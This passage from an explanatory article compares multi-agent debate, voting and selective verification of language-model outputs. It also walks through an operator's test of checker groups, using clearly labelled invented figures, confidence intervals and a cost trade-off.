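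This gain, the largest in the study, came from dividing the work rather than checking it. The designed group also had a Python program that coordinated the agents and picked the winning investor, while the vote did not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts this program as a resource that was not matched between the two. The design raised GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1% to 36.1% and did almost nothing for GPT-4o, which often failed at the individual steps.

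Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies, including these, and separated comparisons against a single answer from those against several answers or a matched budget. Groups beat a single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared against a vote over several answers. Across 474 comparisons with these stronger opponents, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Most of the studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, and about a third of the configurations came from one study, so the average doesn't show how groups perform in general. In Tran and Kiela's results, which matched the number of thinking tokens, groups scored only 0.7 points lower.

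In a new experiment with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate scored 56.7% on 250 general-knowledge questions, against 58.1% for voting with a similar amount of computation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. An operator who treats unanimity as a sign that an answer is safe would therefore be misled much more often by the debate, even though it was about as accurate.

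### Checking only where it matters

An operator can also save money by checking some outputs more thoroughly than others. Zheng and colleagues built a controller that chooses among 37 checking plans for each proposed action. The plans combine another look at the same data, a second model, an independent source, a program-based check and referral to a human. The controller isn't told whether an action is safe. It chooses using information that would be available in a real system, such as the age of the data, error messages from tools and which sources seem to be working. It picks the plan with the best balance of cost, completed tasks and unsafe actions, based on past cases with similar signs.

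Executing every proposal would have been unsafe in 44.2% of the simulated scenarios. When Zheng and colleagues set the controller a target of at most 5%, it completed 38.2% of scenarios safely without a human and let 1.9% end in an unsafe action. It passed another 31.4% to a human and blocked most of the rest. The unsafe actions made up nearly 5% of the scenarios that the controller completed itself. Human reviews accounted for more than 60% of its cost, and the simulation assumed that humans never make mistakes.

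Giving the controller the same budget as a fixed rule is a fairer test of how well it selects checks. With the budget of a two-model vote, the controller reduced unsafe outcomes from 27.8% to 12.7% and increased safely completed tasks from 40.6% to 51.7%. This version made hardly any referrals to humans, so most of the gain came from choosing better checks.

The controller relies on new cases resembling past ones. Zheng and colleagues removed each type of fault in turn from the data it learned from, then tested it on that type. The unsafe share rose to 16% and 26% in two of the six conditions, despite the 5% target. One condition was a partial data update, and in the other it was unclear whether an earlier action had gone through. An operator who uses selective checking should therefore also send a random sample of outputs for full review, including some that look safe.

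In a task with several steps, checks are more useful at the steps that fail most often. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that places verifiers where errors have been most common. This placement gave higher final accuracy than random or evenly spaced placement on the same checking budget. In Anchan and Sen's model, a verifier that catches 40% of failures, followed by a retry, removes 3.6 failures per hundred at a step that fails 10% of the time, but only 0.4 at a step that fails 1% of the time.

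Early checks can also prevent wasted work. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the typical error entered 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. A verifier that reads only the final answer would find such an error after the agents had spent most of the budget. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, advises teams to run fixed-rule checks as early as possible and to match the depth of review to the risk of a change. This advice is not a measured result, but it makes sense because cheap fixed-rule checks leave fewer outputs for expensive checkers to review.

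### A test an operator can run

An operator can't learn from these studies whether a particular group of checkers is worth its cost, because that depends on the errors in the operator's own work. To find out, the operator needs to test the checkers on outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. For example, the operator could collect 200 different summaries of clinical trials and make sure that 40 contain an error. The best errors to use are past mistakes, and the operator can plant others by changing a figure, dropping a qualification or putting a wrong number in the article that the checkers read. Some correct summaries should contain harmless changes, so that a checker can't do well by rejecting anything unusual.

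The operator holds the prompts, models and acceptance rule constant, runs each checker separately on all 200 outputs, and records every verdict. In this example, the group accepts an output only if all three checkers approve it. The results below are invented.

| Arrangement | Wrong outputs approved, out of 40 | Right outputs rejected, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A alone | 8 | 16 |
| Checker B alone | 10 | 8 |
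| Checker C alone | 12 | 16 |
| All three | 5 | 31 |
| A and B, without C | 6 | 21 |
| A and C, without B | 6 | 27 |
| B and C, without A | 7 | 21 |
| A alone, with three times the budget | 5 | 12 |

If the checkers' mistakes were independent, all three would approve a wrong output with probability $0.20\times0.25\times0.30=1.5\%$, or 0.6 of the 40. All three actually approved five. A and B both approved six, when we would expect two. An overlap that large between A and B would arise by chance about once in 800 tests, so even 40 wrong outputs are enough to reveal strong dependence. The operator should then read the five outputs that every checker approved, because a shared source or a criterion missing from every prompt may explain why all three missed the errors.

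Removing one checker at a time shows what each contributes. Without C, the group approves one more wrong output and rejects ten fewer right ones. C approved 12 wrong outputs by itself, but it helps the group only by catching the one error that A and B both missed.

The last row compares checker A with the group at an equal budget. Given as many tokens as all three checkers together, A approves as many wrong outputs as the group and rejects 19 fewer right ones. If this result holds up, the operator should buy more reasoning from A and drop the other two. Because the highest of three scores is partly luck, the operator should choose the best single checker on one half of the outputs and compare it with the group on the other half.

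### Adjusting for how common errors are

The test contains far more errors than most real work, so its totals can overstate how useful C would be. Suppose only 5% of the operator's real summaries are wrong. In every thousand summaries, C would catch about 1.25 errors that A and B miss, and reject about 59 correct summaries that they approve. C would be worth keeping only if a missed error does at least 48 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected summary, even before counting the cost of running the check.

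If the group sends rejected outputs back for revision, the operator also has to count how many wrong outputs revision repairs and how many right ones it breaks. Suppose it repairs 18 of the 35 wrong outputs the group rejected in the test and breaks 6 of the 31 right ones. Accuracy in the test rises from 80% to 86%. But in a thousand real summaries, revision at the same rates would repair about 22 and break about 36, so accuracy would fall.

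Revision repairs 45% of the wrong outputs in this test and breaks 3.75% of the right ones. At these rates, it breaks as many outputs as it repairs when initial accuracy is $0.45/(0.45+0.0375)$, or 92%, and breaks more than it repairs when accuracy is higher. Because 95% of real summaries are right before review, the operator should have a person look at the rejected ones or limit revision to errors that an external check has confirmed.

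### How much 200 outputs can establish

Most of these conclusions are less certain than the counts suggest. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Quantity | Result in the test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved by A alone | 20% | 10% to 35% |
| Wrong outputs approved by all three | 12.5% | 5% to 26% |
| Wrong outputs that only C catches | 2.5% | 0.4% to 13% |
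| Right outputs that only C rejects | 6.3% | 3% to 11% |
| Accuracy above which revision does harm | 92% | 84% to 97% |

The operator can be fairly confident that C rejects a noticeable number of good summaries. But C might catch almost no errors or one in eight, and that difference could decide whether it is worth its cost. The operator also can't tell from the test whether revision helps at 95% accuracy, because the break-even point could be above or below 95%. A with a larger budget approved the same number of wrong outputs as the group, but their true rates could easily differ by several percentage points.

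The operator would need to test the group on roughly 170 wrong outputs to estimate its false approval rate to within about 5 percentage points. Even if the group had caught all 40 errors, its actual rate of false approvals could be as high as 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the operator would need about 300 wrong outputs, and the group would have to catch them all.

Running the same outputs again doesn't make up for a small test. Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable readings of hazard pages from only nine substances, so they put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. It is better to enlarge the test with mistakes that people later find in accepted outputs, and with a random sample of accepted outputs that a person has checked against the original evidence.
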